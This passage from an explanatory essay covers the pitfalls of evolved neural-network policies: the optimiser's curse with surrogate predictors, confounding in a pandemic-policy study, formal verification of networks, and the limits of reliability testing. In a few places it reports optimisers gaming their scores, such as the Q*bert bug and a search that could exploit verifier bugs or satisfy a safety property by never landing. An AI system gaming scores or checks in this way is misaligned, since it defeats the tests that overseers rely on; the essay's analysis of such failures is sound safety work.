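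Scoring the winner again on independent data removes the selection bias. If the policies were equally good, the winner's 19-unit lead would disappear on average. But if researchers rescore ten finalists and report the best new score, about 8 units of bias return. And if they rescore the winner with a second predictor whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first one's, about 15 units remain. Two predictors trained on the same records may well be that similar.

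Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what was plausible beforehand. With τ at 10 and errors of 5, the correction keeps 80% of the winner's apparent lead, reducing it from 43.0 to 34.4. The correction requires knowing how large the errors are, which is hardest for untried policies.

### New policies and thin data

So far, every policy has had errors of the same size. Suppose instead that 9,000 policies resemble ones in the historical data and have typical errors of 2 units, while 1,000 are unfamiliar and have typical errors of 10. If all the policies are equally good, the highest-scoring familiar one will look about 8 units too good and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 32, so an unfamiliar policy will almost always score highest overall. This would usually happen even if every unfamiliar policy were actually 15 units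 worse.

The predictor has no record of how new policies turn out, which is a problem for a method whose main attraction is finding them. Miikkulainen and colleagues say the method can discover "effective solutions that do not already exist".

Some surprising solutions are real, but a discovery and an error can look equally impressive until someone tests them properly. *Optimization of Neural Network Designs*, a chapter of the neuroevolution textbook, describes evolved web pages with garish colours that broke the usual design rules and beat the human designers' version by 45%. The same passage praises the discovery that basil does well under constant light, although the journal retracted the study behind it.

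People also sometimes disagree about what counts as a discovery. When Cully's group evolved gaits for their six-legged robot, they expected every gait to require the feet to touch the ground at some point. But the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this as a valid solution, which it is if the robot doesn't have to carry anything.

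In the pandemic study, the predictor's uncertainty often grew quickly over time for policies with few restrictions. Few countries had lifted their measures by May 2020, so there was little data on what happened next. Miikkulainen and colleagues called these recommendations only indicative, but they also took the wide uncertainty as a sign that such policies leave a country vulnerable to new waves. That may be partly right, because a small error in the growth rate matters more when cases are multiplying. But the uncertainty also reflects missing data, which isn't evidence that a policy is dangerous.

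### Governments close things for a reason

A predictor can learn the wrong relationship from historical data even when there is plenty of it. Governments usually imposed restrictions because cases were rising, which creates confounding, since the rise in cases also affects the restrictions' apparent result.

Suppose closing workplaces always cuts the daily growth factor R by 10%. In one region, R would be 1.20 with workplaces open, so the government closes them and R falls to 1.08. In another, R is 1.02 and workplaces stay open. New cases then grow by 8% a day where workplaces are closed and by 2% where they are open. A model fitted only to these two regions would predict that closing workplaces makes the disease spread faster.

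The predictor in the 2020 study had some protection against this. Its inputs included recent growth, so it could compare places where the epidemic had been developing in a similar way. The rule that stricter measures never increase the predicted growth also helped, but it can only make a closure that seemed harmful seem useless, and can't recover the true 10%. If the predictor showed no effect from a closure, the search would drop it as a burden with no benefit.

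Confounding can also make measures look too effective. Frightened people may stay at home in the same week the government orders them to, and the predictor would then attribute the effect of their fear to the order. This might help explain why the predictor so greatly overestimated the effect of Italy's March lockdown, although Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest other causes.

An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem, because a confounded predictor can forecast well as long as governments keep reacting to rising cases in the same way. An evolved policy may break that pattern, for example by closing schools while cases are still low, and the forecasts can then fail. More records of the same kind reduce random errors but leave the confounding in place. Randomizing where or when a measure starts would remove it.

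The land-use predictor largely avoids this problem because it learned from BLUE, a carbon model whose calculations don't depend on why land use changed in the past.

### Can the search protect itself?

One remedy is to penalise policies for leaving the data:

adjusted score = predicted outcome − k × estimated error

The penalty has to be large to change which policy wins. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar policies, k = 1 lowers the best unfamiliar score from 32 to 22 and the best familiar one from 8 to 6, so the unfamiliar policy still wins. The order reverses only when k is more than about 3. At k = 3.5, however, a new policy that was truly 20 units better than the rest would typically score 20 − 35 = −15, and the search would discard it. A strong penalty therefore protects people from the predictor's errors, but it also gives up much of the novelty that justified the search.

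The penalty also depends on a trustworthy estimate of the error. Miikkulainen and colleagues trained a second model to estimate their predictor's errors. Its 95% intervals contained the true growth factor on 92.9% of the test days, close to the intended rate. But the researchers drew those days at random from the same countries and period as the training data, so the test provides little evidence of how reliable the intervals would be for a combination of closures that nobody had tried. They showed users the uncertainty but didn't include it in the fitness score, and listed including it as a possible next step.

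Another option is an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several predictors. If four predictors make independent errors of 5 units, their average has an error of 2.5 units, and the selection bias falls from 19 to about 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bias only falls to about 18. Training the same kind of network four times on the same records may therefore reduce the bias only slightly. Combining the network with epidemiological models, as Miikkulainen and colleagues proposed for future work, is more promising because those models contain knowledge about how diseases spread. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but models that agree may still be wrong if they rely on the same faulty case data.

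Retraining deals with the problem most directly, since it collects data where the search has gone. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* demonstrates it on a small invented problem, where both the context C and the action A are single numbers and the outcome is

O = −|A − 3 sin(C/2)|

The program started with the results of ten random actions. In each round it retrained the predictor, evolved policies for 20 generations and tried the best one once. After 125 trials the policy was close to optimal, while evolution without a predictor was still far from optimal after 1,000. A wrong prediction did no harm here, because the next trial revealed the error and a failed trial had no consequences.

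The paper also argues that the method is safer than ordinary reinforcement learning because only policies that the surrogate rates highly reach the real world. This should keep out many plainly bad policies. But the highly rated policies are also the most likely to have ratings inflated by the surrogate's errors, so a high rating is weak protection where a single failure could kill someone.

Retraining doesn't always work, even in simulation. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (Monsia, Francon and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt in a competition on adding chlorine to drinking water. The team evolved networks with NEAT and retrained the predictor over four rounds. The final controllers had costs between 864 and 3,709, but their scores for breaking the chlorine limits were almost the same, between 0.173 and 0.175.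 The team suggested there had been "little, if any learning". Four rounds is a small test, and better starting data might have helped. The networks were also scored on only two of the competition's five goals, and the other three hardly improved. Further retraining would have made the forecasts of those two goals more accurate, but it wouldn't have added the other three to the score.

Surprisingly, imperfect training can be a defence. Miikkulainen and colleagues attribute much of the method's success on earlier benchmarks to "incompletely trained" predictors and prescriptors, which have a regularising effect: they keep the policy from fitting the quirks of the data. This is plausible because a small network can't follow every narrow spike in a predictor's errors, and a search that stops early may miss the largest ones. In the invented problem, the evolved policy didn't exactly match the actions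 that the latest predictor rated best, because it had also adapted to earlier predictors with different errors.

But this only helps with errors that are narrow or that change from round to round. Confounding would bias every predictor in the same direction, across a wide range of policies. The pandemic search also seems to have used one predictor for all 110 generations, so errors could not average out across successive predictors.

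An imperfect surrogate can also make the search worse. *Optimization of Neural Network Designs* describes an experiment on the simulated helicopter in which surrogates predicted how well evolution would perform with different settings, such as the mutation rate. Using a random forest as the surrogate improved the results significantly, but a simple quadratic formula was so unreliable that the search did worse than with no surrogate.

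Researchers could test the regularisation claim by running evolution for longer against a fixed predictor and trying the best policy from each generation in the real domain or a separate simulator. If the real score began to fall while the predicted score kept rising, stopping early would help, and the experiment would show roughly when to stop.

### What reinforcement learning has in common

Reinforcement learning has nearly all of these problems. A badly chosen reward misleads it just as a badly chosen fitness score misleads evolution, and the Q\*bert bug would raise the score of any algorithm that found it. If it trains on a model learned from historical data, it inherits that model's errors and confounding. If that model is a neural network, gradient methods might even find its errors faster, because the gradient points towards whatever raises the forecast. In the conciseness experiment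 with language models, reinforcement learning without a strong penalty produced nonsense, while evolution strategies did not.

The optimiser's curse applies whenever someone picks the best of many candidates, including the best of several reinforcement learning runs. Evolution selects this way in every generation, and a search with conflicting goals does so along the whole Pareto front. If an official compares twenty policies from the front, all twenty forecasts are likely to be too optimistic, and the official may prefer the one with the largest error.

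## Why is it hard to prove that an evolved network is safe?

Selection makes the winning network's score look better than it should. But a correct proof that every input in a stated range leads to an acceptable output holds no matter how many networks the search tried. Proofs would therefore be especially useful for evolved networks, though they are hard to obtain, mostly for reasons that apply to every neural network.

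### What a proof needs

Someone has to state a property, choose a range of inputs, and use a method that covers every input in that range. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, write the problem as an implication, which in simpler notation is

(x is in the range) and (y = F(x)) ⇒ (y has the property)

A counterexample is an input in the range whose output lacks the property, and a single one refutes the claim.

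Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, in which the first input also has a connection that skips the neuron and goes straight to the output:

y = x₁ − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit) and is a very common activation function. A ReLU neuron is active if z is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. Suppose both inputs can be anything from −1 to 1, and y is a steering command that must never fall below −1.5.

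The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

x₁ + x₂ is in [−2, 2]

max(0, x₁ + x₂) is in [0, 2]

y is in [−1 − 2, 1 − 0] = [−3, 1]

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y ≥ −1.5. For y to reach −3, x₁ would have to be −1 in the first term and 1 inside the neuron. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two appearances of x₁ as unrelated.

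Splitting the problem into two cases removes the looseness:

neuron inactive: y = x₁, which is in [−1, 1]

neuron active: y = x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) = −x₂, which is in [−1, 1]

The output is therefore always between −1 and 1, which proves the property. But a network with n such neurons can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Only some neurons need splitting. If both inputs were between 0.1 and 1, the neuron in the example would always be active, so it would have only one case. Engineers call such a neuron stable.

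You can also tighten the bounds without examining every case, as Everett explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021). One way is to enclose each neuron's curve between straight lines. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. Substituting this line gives y ≥ x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, so y is at least −2, which is better than −3 but still not enough.

Another way is to divide the input range. If we cut the range of x₁ into pieces of width w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 − w for y, so four pieces of width 0.5 are enough to prove the property without splitting the neuron. This works well when there are few inputs, but cutting each of the two-legged walker's 24 inputs into four would produce about 3 × 10¹⁴ pieces.

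### Hard in theory, often solvable in practice

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note in *OVERT*. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but a method that could quickly settle every verification problem of this kind would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none so far. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

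*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification tools, including a set of test problems that illustrates the difficulty. Each problem starts as a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false statements and up to 500 conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Edoardo Manino turned each puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. The inputs are the truth values, as numbers from 0 to 1. The first output can reach 1 only if every condition holds, and the second is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A proof that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero or less is therefore also a proof that the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 100 statements has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false.

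NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that prevents drones from colliding with other aircraft. Its original controller looks up advice in tables that take up over two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks that approximate the tables in about three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and uses five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, to choose among five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

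Katz's group wrote ten properties for these networks. Checking them originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The competition still uses these properties, checking four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 problems. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The tools proved the property in 139 of the settled cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so a quarter of these claims about much-studied networks were false.

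### What the tools can do in 2026

The competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, on networks with between 100 and 138 million weights and biases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like the other leading tools, it runs on graphics processors, starts with straight-line bounds for the whole input range and splits the problem only where they are too loose. Results on some of the sets vary a lot:

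| Networks | Weights and biases | Property | Average time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays in safe states | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | The image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | about 17 min | 20 of 21 |
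| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | not given | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 6 min | 38 of 60 |

The number of weights matters less than one might expect. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary, whereas the CIFAR-100 classifiers have 3,072 inputs.

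The last row looks worse than it is, because Konstantin Kaulen chose many of those problems for their difficulty. He drew them from a set of 60,000, and when he ran α,β-CROWN on the full set with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it ran out of time on 5%. Each proof also covers only tiny changes to one test image, so it provides no guarantee for a photograph that isn't close to that image.

The language models that researchers have fine-tuned with evolution strategies are far larger than any network in the competition. One of the competition's test sets consists of small vision transformers, which are image classifiers similar in structure to language models. They have at most 76,000 weights and biases because their designers used fewer layers to make them easier to verify. A language model with three billion weights is about 40,000 times as large.

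### Can people trust the proof?

Verification tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The worst tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a correct one.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice that a tool has wrongly reported a proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. Some test sets therefore have answers fixed in advance, including Manino's puzzles and a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

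Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verification tools use exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. If a property is proved with a margin of only a millionth, the network might violate it on the actual chip. Proving the property with a wider margin than the machine needs reduces this risk.

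### From one decision to a whole journey

The proofs described so far cover a single decision. But a controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input, so engineers also need to know where a long series of decisions can lead. They combine the network with a model of the machine and calculate every state that the combined system can reach. If none of these states is dangerous, the system is safe in the model.

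Any looseness in the bounds tends to grow from step to step. Consider a controller that halves a position error x each time:

u = 0.5x

new x = x − u

If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. Interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 1.5 because it treats x and the controller's output, u, as unrelated. After ten steps, it gives about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. The controller brings x close to zero, but this method can't prove it because the calculated range grows with each step.

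Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, dealt with this by dividing the possible states into small cells. One of their examples was a simulated car with an engine too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step, the network chooses to push left, push right or do nothing (u = −1, 1 or 0), and the position p and speed v change by

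p ← p + v

v ← v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p)

where δ is an unknown disturbance. The network had five hidden layers of 30 neurons. Julian and Kochenderfer used 341,523 cells, each covering a small range of positions and speeds. For every cell, a verification tool found which choices the network could make anywhere inside it. The researchers then calculated where each choice could take the car from any point in the cell, and marked every cell it might reach.

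The calculation started with all the cells marked, since the car could begin anywhere, and was repeated step by step. The marked region shrank until it contained only the goal. This proved that in the model, with no disturbance, the car reaches the top from every starting state. The method could still prove this with disturbances of up to 0.25, a quarter of the engine's full push.

Julian and Kochenderfer also compared proof with testing. They tested the network at 100 random points in each cell, 34 million in total, but missed one choice that it could make in one cell. ReluVal, a fast verification tool, found every choice in 73 seconds, less than half the time the sampling took. Reluplex, an older tool, took about 16 hours.

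Where the car moves slowly, a large cell can overlap with the region it leads to, so the calculation can't rule out that the car stays in that cell for ever. The researchers kept dividing such cells until the overlap was gone. This is practical with two state variables, but the number of cells rises steeply as variables are added. The cart with two poles has six variables, and if each pair needed as many cells as the car's two variables did, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ cells.

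Sidrane and colleagues avoid much of the growth in error by tracking how the variables depend on each other across several steps. Their method proves properties only for a limited time. For example, a proof that a pendulum stays above a certain angle for ten steps doesn't cover later steps.

Closed-loop verification has its own, smaller competition, which had four tools and 12 test problems in 2026 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

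### What is different about an evolved network?

A safety proof depends on the finished network, so if evolution and gradient descent produced the same weights and structure, the same proof would cover both. In practice, they often produce different kinds of networks, and some features of evolved networks make safety harder to prove.

Connections that skip layers are mostly an inconvenience. Some tools accept only ordinary layers, but an engineer can rewrite the network to fit. In the first example, x₁ is never below −1, so max(0, x₁ + 1) − 1 always equals x₁, and a second hidden neuron can carry x₁ through the layer. That neuron is always active, so it adds no cases to check. James Ferlez converted one family of networks in the competition, which had several parallel paths, to ordinary layers with many zero weights because many tools couldn't read the original form.

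Most verification tools take networks in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, so somebody has to write a converter for each evolutionary program that stores its genomes in its own format. A mistake in the conversion would produce a valid proof about the wrong network, so the engineer should check that the original and converted networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Loops are harder, because the output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current ones. One approach is to make a copy of the network for every time step. A pole-balancing network with two hidden neurons then becomes one with 200,000 over the half-hour test. Another is to find a range that the network's memory can never leave. Suppose a neuron updates its memory m by

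m ← 0.5m + x

with x between −1 and 1. If m is between −2 and 2, the new m is also between −2 and 2, so it stays there for ever, and one calculation covers any length of time. With 1.1 in place of 0.5, no such range exists. The S-shaped neurons in NEAT always output a number between 0 and 1, which limits the memory automatically, although that range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

Mixed activation functions also make proofs harder. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so verification tools can handle each piece separately and get exact answers. A smooth curve has none, so the tools can only enclose it between bounds. An S-shaped curve is easier to bound than a sine wave because its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the input range, while a sine wave can peak in between. For example, sin(z) is 0 at z = 0 and 0.14 at z = 3, but it reaches 1 between them.

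Ivanov and colleagues used a different method to verify networks with S-shaped neurons. The standard S-shaped curve σ satisfies the equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so they could rewrite the whole network as a set of differential equations and use existing tools for physical systems. They also proved that a computer can, in principle, always settle such problems for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions. For deeper networks, whether this is possible depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory.

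Verification tools now support unusual networks better than they did. The descriptions of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which came first and third in the 2026 competition, list recurrent networks and several smooth activation functions. Another entrant accepts only ReLUs in ordinary or convolutional layers. None of the 13 descriptions mentions spiking networks like the ones that landed the Delft drone. These are hard to verify because each neuron has a memory and a threshold that may need a separate case at every time step.

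### A score is not a specification

Clavière and colleagues point out that engineers usually can't write a complete specification for a neural network. They often have only examples of correct outputs for particular inputs, which don't define the correct outputs for other inputs. Researchers therefore verify partial properties, such as "if the inputs are in this range, the output must be in that one".

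An evolved controller may have no examples of correct outputs to check it against. Engineers could compare an ACAS Xu network's advice with the original tables, but the Delft drone had no such reference. Its score rewarded fast, gentle landings without specifying the correct thrust at a height of one metre and a divergence of 2.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a reward isn't a specification either. Sometimes the score contains a usable limit. In pole balancing, for example, both poles must stay within 36 degrees of upright, and an engineer could try to prove that this holds over time. An average, such as mean touchdown speed, is less helpful because it allows a few very hard landings.

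### Are small evolved networks easier to verify?

Many evolved controllers are tiny by current standards. NEAT balanced two poles without speed readings using at most two hidden neurons, and the gentlest of the Delft networks had one. The land-use network had 16. If those 16 were ReLUs, each would be either on or off, giving at most 65,536 combinations, which a computer could check one by one. The 32 hidden neurons in the pandemic network would give about four billion, which would still be possible to check with good bounds. The ACAS Xu networks have almost ten times as many neurons as the pandemic network, and verification tools can prove or disprove all their properties.

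The competition's small control systems are perhaps the closest comparison to evolved networks. They have two to six inputs, and three tools settled every problem. Six of the 12 answers were counterexamples, though, so small networks are easier to check but not necessarily safer.

Evolution doesn't guarantee a small network. NEAT tends to produce one, but Such and colleagues evolved millions of weights in a network whose structure people had chosen. Gradient descent can train small networks too. So if an evolved network is easier to verify, that is because it is small, and the search method matters only indirectly.

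Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter, a program used to create problems for the competition, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but fewer of its neurons are stable, which gives verification tools more cases to consider. Useless neurons that survive in an evolved network could have a similar effect, so removing them before verification may help.

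### Putting a verifier inside the search

Published proofs about evolved networks appear to be scarce. The test problem descriptions in the 2026 competition report mention no evolved networks, and Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks to imitate a precomputed policy. Everett wrote in 2021 that designers rarely built verification into the learning process, but there are now some examples outside evolution. The small control systems in the competition come from cersyve, a research toolkit that includes verifier-guided training, and the classifiers in the last row of the table come from a method meant to produce provable networks.

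Evolution can help in one way, because it can select on any score, including the result of a proof attempt. The simplest approach would reject every network that a tool couldn't verify, but early in the search probably no network would pass, and selection would have no way to rank them. A better score is the bound that the tool computes on the network's output. If the output must stay above −1.5 and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −3 for one network and −2 for another, neither is proven safe, but the second is closer. Selecting on such bounds would favour networks that behave well and are easy to verify.

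Computing time limits how thoroughly candidates can be verified. At 116 seconds each, checking 30,000 candidates would take 40 days on one machine. A practical search would calculate interval bounds for every candidate, which takes little longer than running the network, and use the full method only on a few finalists. It could also add each counterexample to the tests for later generations.

The safety property would need to be defined as carefully as any other score. If the search rewarded only a proof that a drone never lands too hard, it might produce one that hovers until its battery runs out, because a drone that never lands satisfies the property. The search could also exploit bugs in the verifier. If the verifier wrongly reported a proof for one network in 10,000, about three of the 30,000 candidates would pass by mistake, and one of them might win because the safety property hadn't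 restricted it. Checking the winner with a different tool would catch many such errors.

### The model may be wrong

A closed-loop proof covers a model of the machine, and that model has a reality gap just as a simulator does. The Delft group's 20-neuron network switched its thrust faster than the real motors could follow. If a model had assumed that motors respond instantly, a correct proof of gentle landings would have been possible in principle, but the real drone would still have hit the ground hard.

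Engineers can include a range of possibilities in the model, such as every motor delay between 5 and 40 milliseconds. The proof then covers any machine within that range. A wider range makes the proof more useful but harder to obtain, and someone has to measure the real machine to check whether the range is wide enough.

Simplifying assumptions can also limit what a proof covers. To verify ACAS Xu as a complete system, Clavière's group assumed that both aircraft fly at the same height and that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and heading. A proof under these assumptions doesn't cover cases where the other pilot turns. The group also criticises an earlier analysis for checking only separate moments in time. In their example, the distance between two aircraft flying straight at each other shrinks by 1,300 feet a second. The danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so a check once a second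 could miss a collision.

The choice of model is especially important when the model is learned from data. Sidrane's group explain that if someone trains a second neural network to imitate the machine and verifies the controller with it, the proof may not hold for the real equations. Their method replaces each curved function with upper and lower bounds that are certain to contain it, so a proof for the bounds also covers the original equations. One set of problems in the competition concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor whose motion is modelled by a trained network. Applying such a result to a real quadrotor would require a proven limit on that network's error.

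### What would anyone prove about policy advice?

Some properties of policy networks are easy to state and prove. For example, a land-use network might be required to keep at least 80% of the cropland in every cell. Verifying this should be quick for a network with 16 hidden neurons, and a program could also enforce it by correcting any recommendation that removed too much. But somebody has to choose the 80%, and the proof wouldn't show that the remaining cropland could feed the people who depend on it.

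No useful pandemic network can meet the natural requirement that a tiny change in the case numbers should never change the advice. The program rounds each output to a whole level, so if the advice ever changes as growth rises smoothly, it must jump at some point. A weaker rule could allow a jump of at most one level, but for schools one level can be the difference between recommending closure and ordering it.

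Another rule might be that faster growth never leads to a milder measure. The competition's latest specification language can express this because a single property can compare two runs of the same network. But the rule could exclude good plans. A government that orders people to stay at home may no longer need a separate limit on gatherings, so one measure could reasonably become milder as the epidemic gets worse.

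Officials would care most about a property such as "hospitals never run out of beds". Proving it would require analyzing the predictor as well as the network, and the predictor learned from historical data and has no guaranteed limit on its error. Small errors in the daily growth factor compound over 180 days, so the proof would have to cover an enormous range of case numbers. Hardly any policy short of a permanent lockdown could keep hospitals below capacity across that whole range.

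## What can testing, explanation and run-time protection show instead?

When nobody can prove a network safe, the usual evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. Simple arithmetic gives the limit of what those tests can show.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a network fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

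(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

After n successes in a row, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The Delft researchers recorded ten landings for each drone controller. Ten perfect landings would have ruled out only failure rates above 26% (3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few trials). Their 250 simulated landings, if all successful, would have ruled out rates above 1.2%.

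Aircraft control needs far lower failure rates. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would require running it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli made the same point in 1993, with a slightly different calculation, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a statistically useful test would take 342 years.

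They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but on the trends they examined, finding the last fault that mattered would still take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The other is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent. Voting among evolved networks from one population would probably help even less, because the networks share ancestors and a simulator.

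Many systems don't need such extreme reliability. If one bad landing in 10,000 is acceptable for a small drone, 30,000 good landings in a row would be enough to show this. At three seconds each, that is 25 hours of descent. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in at least some cases, though probably not all. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

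A program that makes few decisions needs fewer tests. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program making one decision a month could be tested to the aircraft standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A policy network also makes few decisions, but testing it this way requires knowing whether each answer was right, and nobody knows that for pandemic policy.

### Simulation and the search for failures

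A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processor cores can simulate three billion hours of operation in less than two weeks. But because of the reality gap, the result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator.

Random flights are also mostly uneventful. Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 1,000 and the network crashes on 5% of those flights. That is one crash in 20,000 flights, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault for thousands of flights. Testing 200 flights in strong gusts should produce about ten crashes. The engineer can then calculate the overall crash rate by multiplying 5% by the frequency of strong gusts, if that frequency is known.

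A program can also search for failures that nobody has thought of, and evolution suits this job well. The genome could describe the wind, the sensor faults and the starting height, and its fitness could be higher the closer the controller comes to crashing. Each crash gives the designers something specific to fix. But such a search deliberately looks for bad cases, so the share of its flights that end in a crash is not the controller's failure rate. If it finds no crash, a longer or different search might still find one.

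### Why old tests don't count

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody used the trials to choose the network. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers each crash on 10% of landings, and a program tests each one on 50 landings. The chance that a controller survives all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, so about five of the 1,000 will have perfect records. An engineer who saw only one of those records and applied the rule would conclude that the controller crashes on less than 6% of landings, but it would probably crash about five times in 50 new landings.

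As with a surrogate's scores, the remedy is to test the winning network on cases that played no part in its evolution, and to use those cases only once. If the network fails and the developers evolve it further until it passes the same tests, those tests have become part of selection. The same happens to crashes found by a deliberate search once the developers add them to the fitness score.

New tests also need to be different enough from the old ones. Researchers learn little more from fifty landings from the same height in still air than from one. For pandemic policy, they can hold back some countries or dates for testing, but those records come from the same pandemic as the rest and often have the same reporting faults.

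### A guarantee in the form of a probability

Tests can estimate how often a network fails but can't cover every situation. The closed-loop proofs described earlier cover every situation in a model, but they usually don't account for how likely each one is. If some sequence of gusts and pilot errors could cause a collision, the proof fails, even if that sequence is extremely unlikely.

At Stanford University, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, combined the two approaches. As in the proof for the car on the hill, a verification tool finds every action that the network could take in each small cell of possible situations. A model of the aircraft lists the possible results of each action, with their probabilities. The program then calculates an upper limit P on the chance of eventual disaster from each cell:

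P(cell) = max over possible actions of Σ pᵢ · Pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of result i, and Pᵢ is the highest limit among the cells the aircraft could end up in after that result. Cells that are already disasters have P = 1, and the program repeats the calculation until the values converge.

For example, suppose an action has a 70% chance of leading to a region that overlaps two cells, with limits of 0.03 and 0.13, and a 30% chance of leading to a cell with a limit of 0.02. The program assumes the worse of the two cells:

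0.7 · 0.13 + 0.3 · 0.02 = 0.097

If the network might also take another action from the same cell, and that action has a limit of 0.05, the cell still gets the higher limit of 0.097. If the model is right, the true risk may be lower than this but can't be higher.

Katz's group applied this to networks that output advice for a pilot to climb, descend or do neither when another aircraft approaches. Each network had five hidden layers of 25 neurons and four inputs: the difference in height, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they would be within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The disaster was a near collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

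The aircraft model included human error. The pilot responded to each instruction a second late and accelerated in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Every second, the other aircraft was equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or do neither.

The calculated limit on the chance of a near collision depended heavily on cell size. In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at a fixed speed, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1.0, which guarantees nothing. Splitting the cells where the risk was most uncertain raised their number to 12 million and lowered the limit to 0.0268. For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and showed that the chance of a near collision was below 0.0605 from any starting position 40 seconds before the aircraft came close. If both aircraft started in level flight, the limit was 0.0473.

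These limits are per encounter, not per hour of flying. If a dangerous encounter happened once in 1,000 hours, a limit of 0.0605 would allow about six near collisions in 100,000 hours. That rate is far above one in a billion, though Katz and colleagues expect that more computing would tighten the limit. The guarantee also depends on the assumed accelerations, so the true risk could exceed the limit if real pilots respond two seconds late.

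The researchers trained their networks to imitate a table of precomputed advice, but the method would work just as well for an evolved network with as few inputs. The method would be impractical for the pandemic network because its 21 inputs would require far too many cells. Nobody knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes of an untried combination of closures, either.

### Uncertainty estimates for evolved policies

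The developers of evolved policies have mostly taken another route. They try to give decision makers enough information to judge each recommendation themselves.

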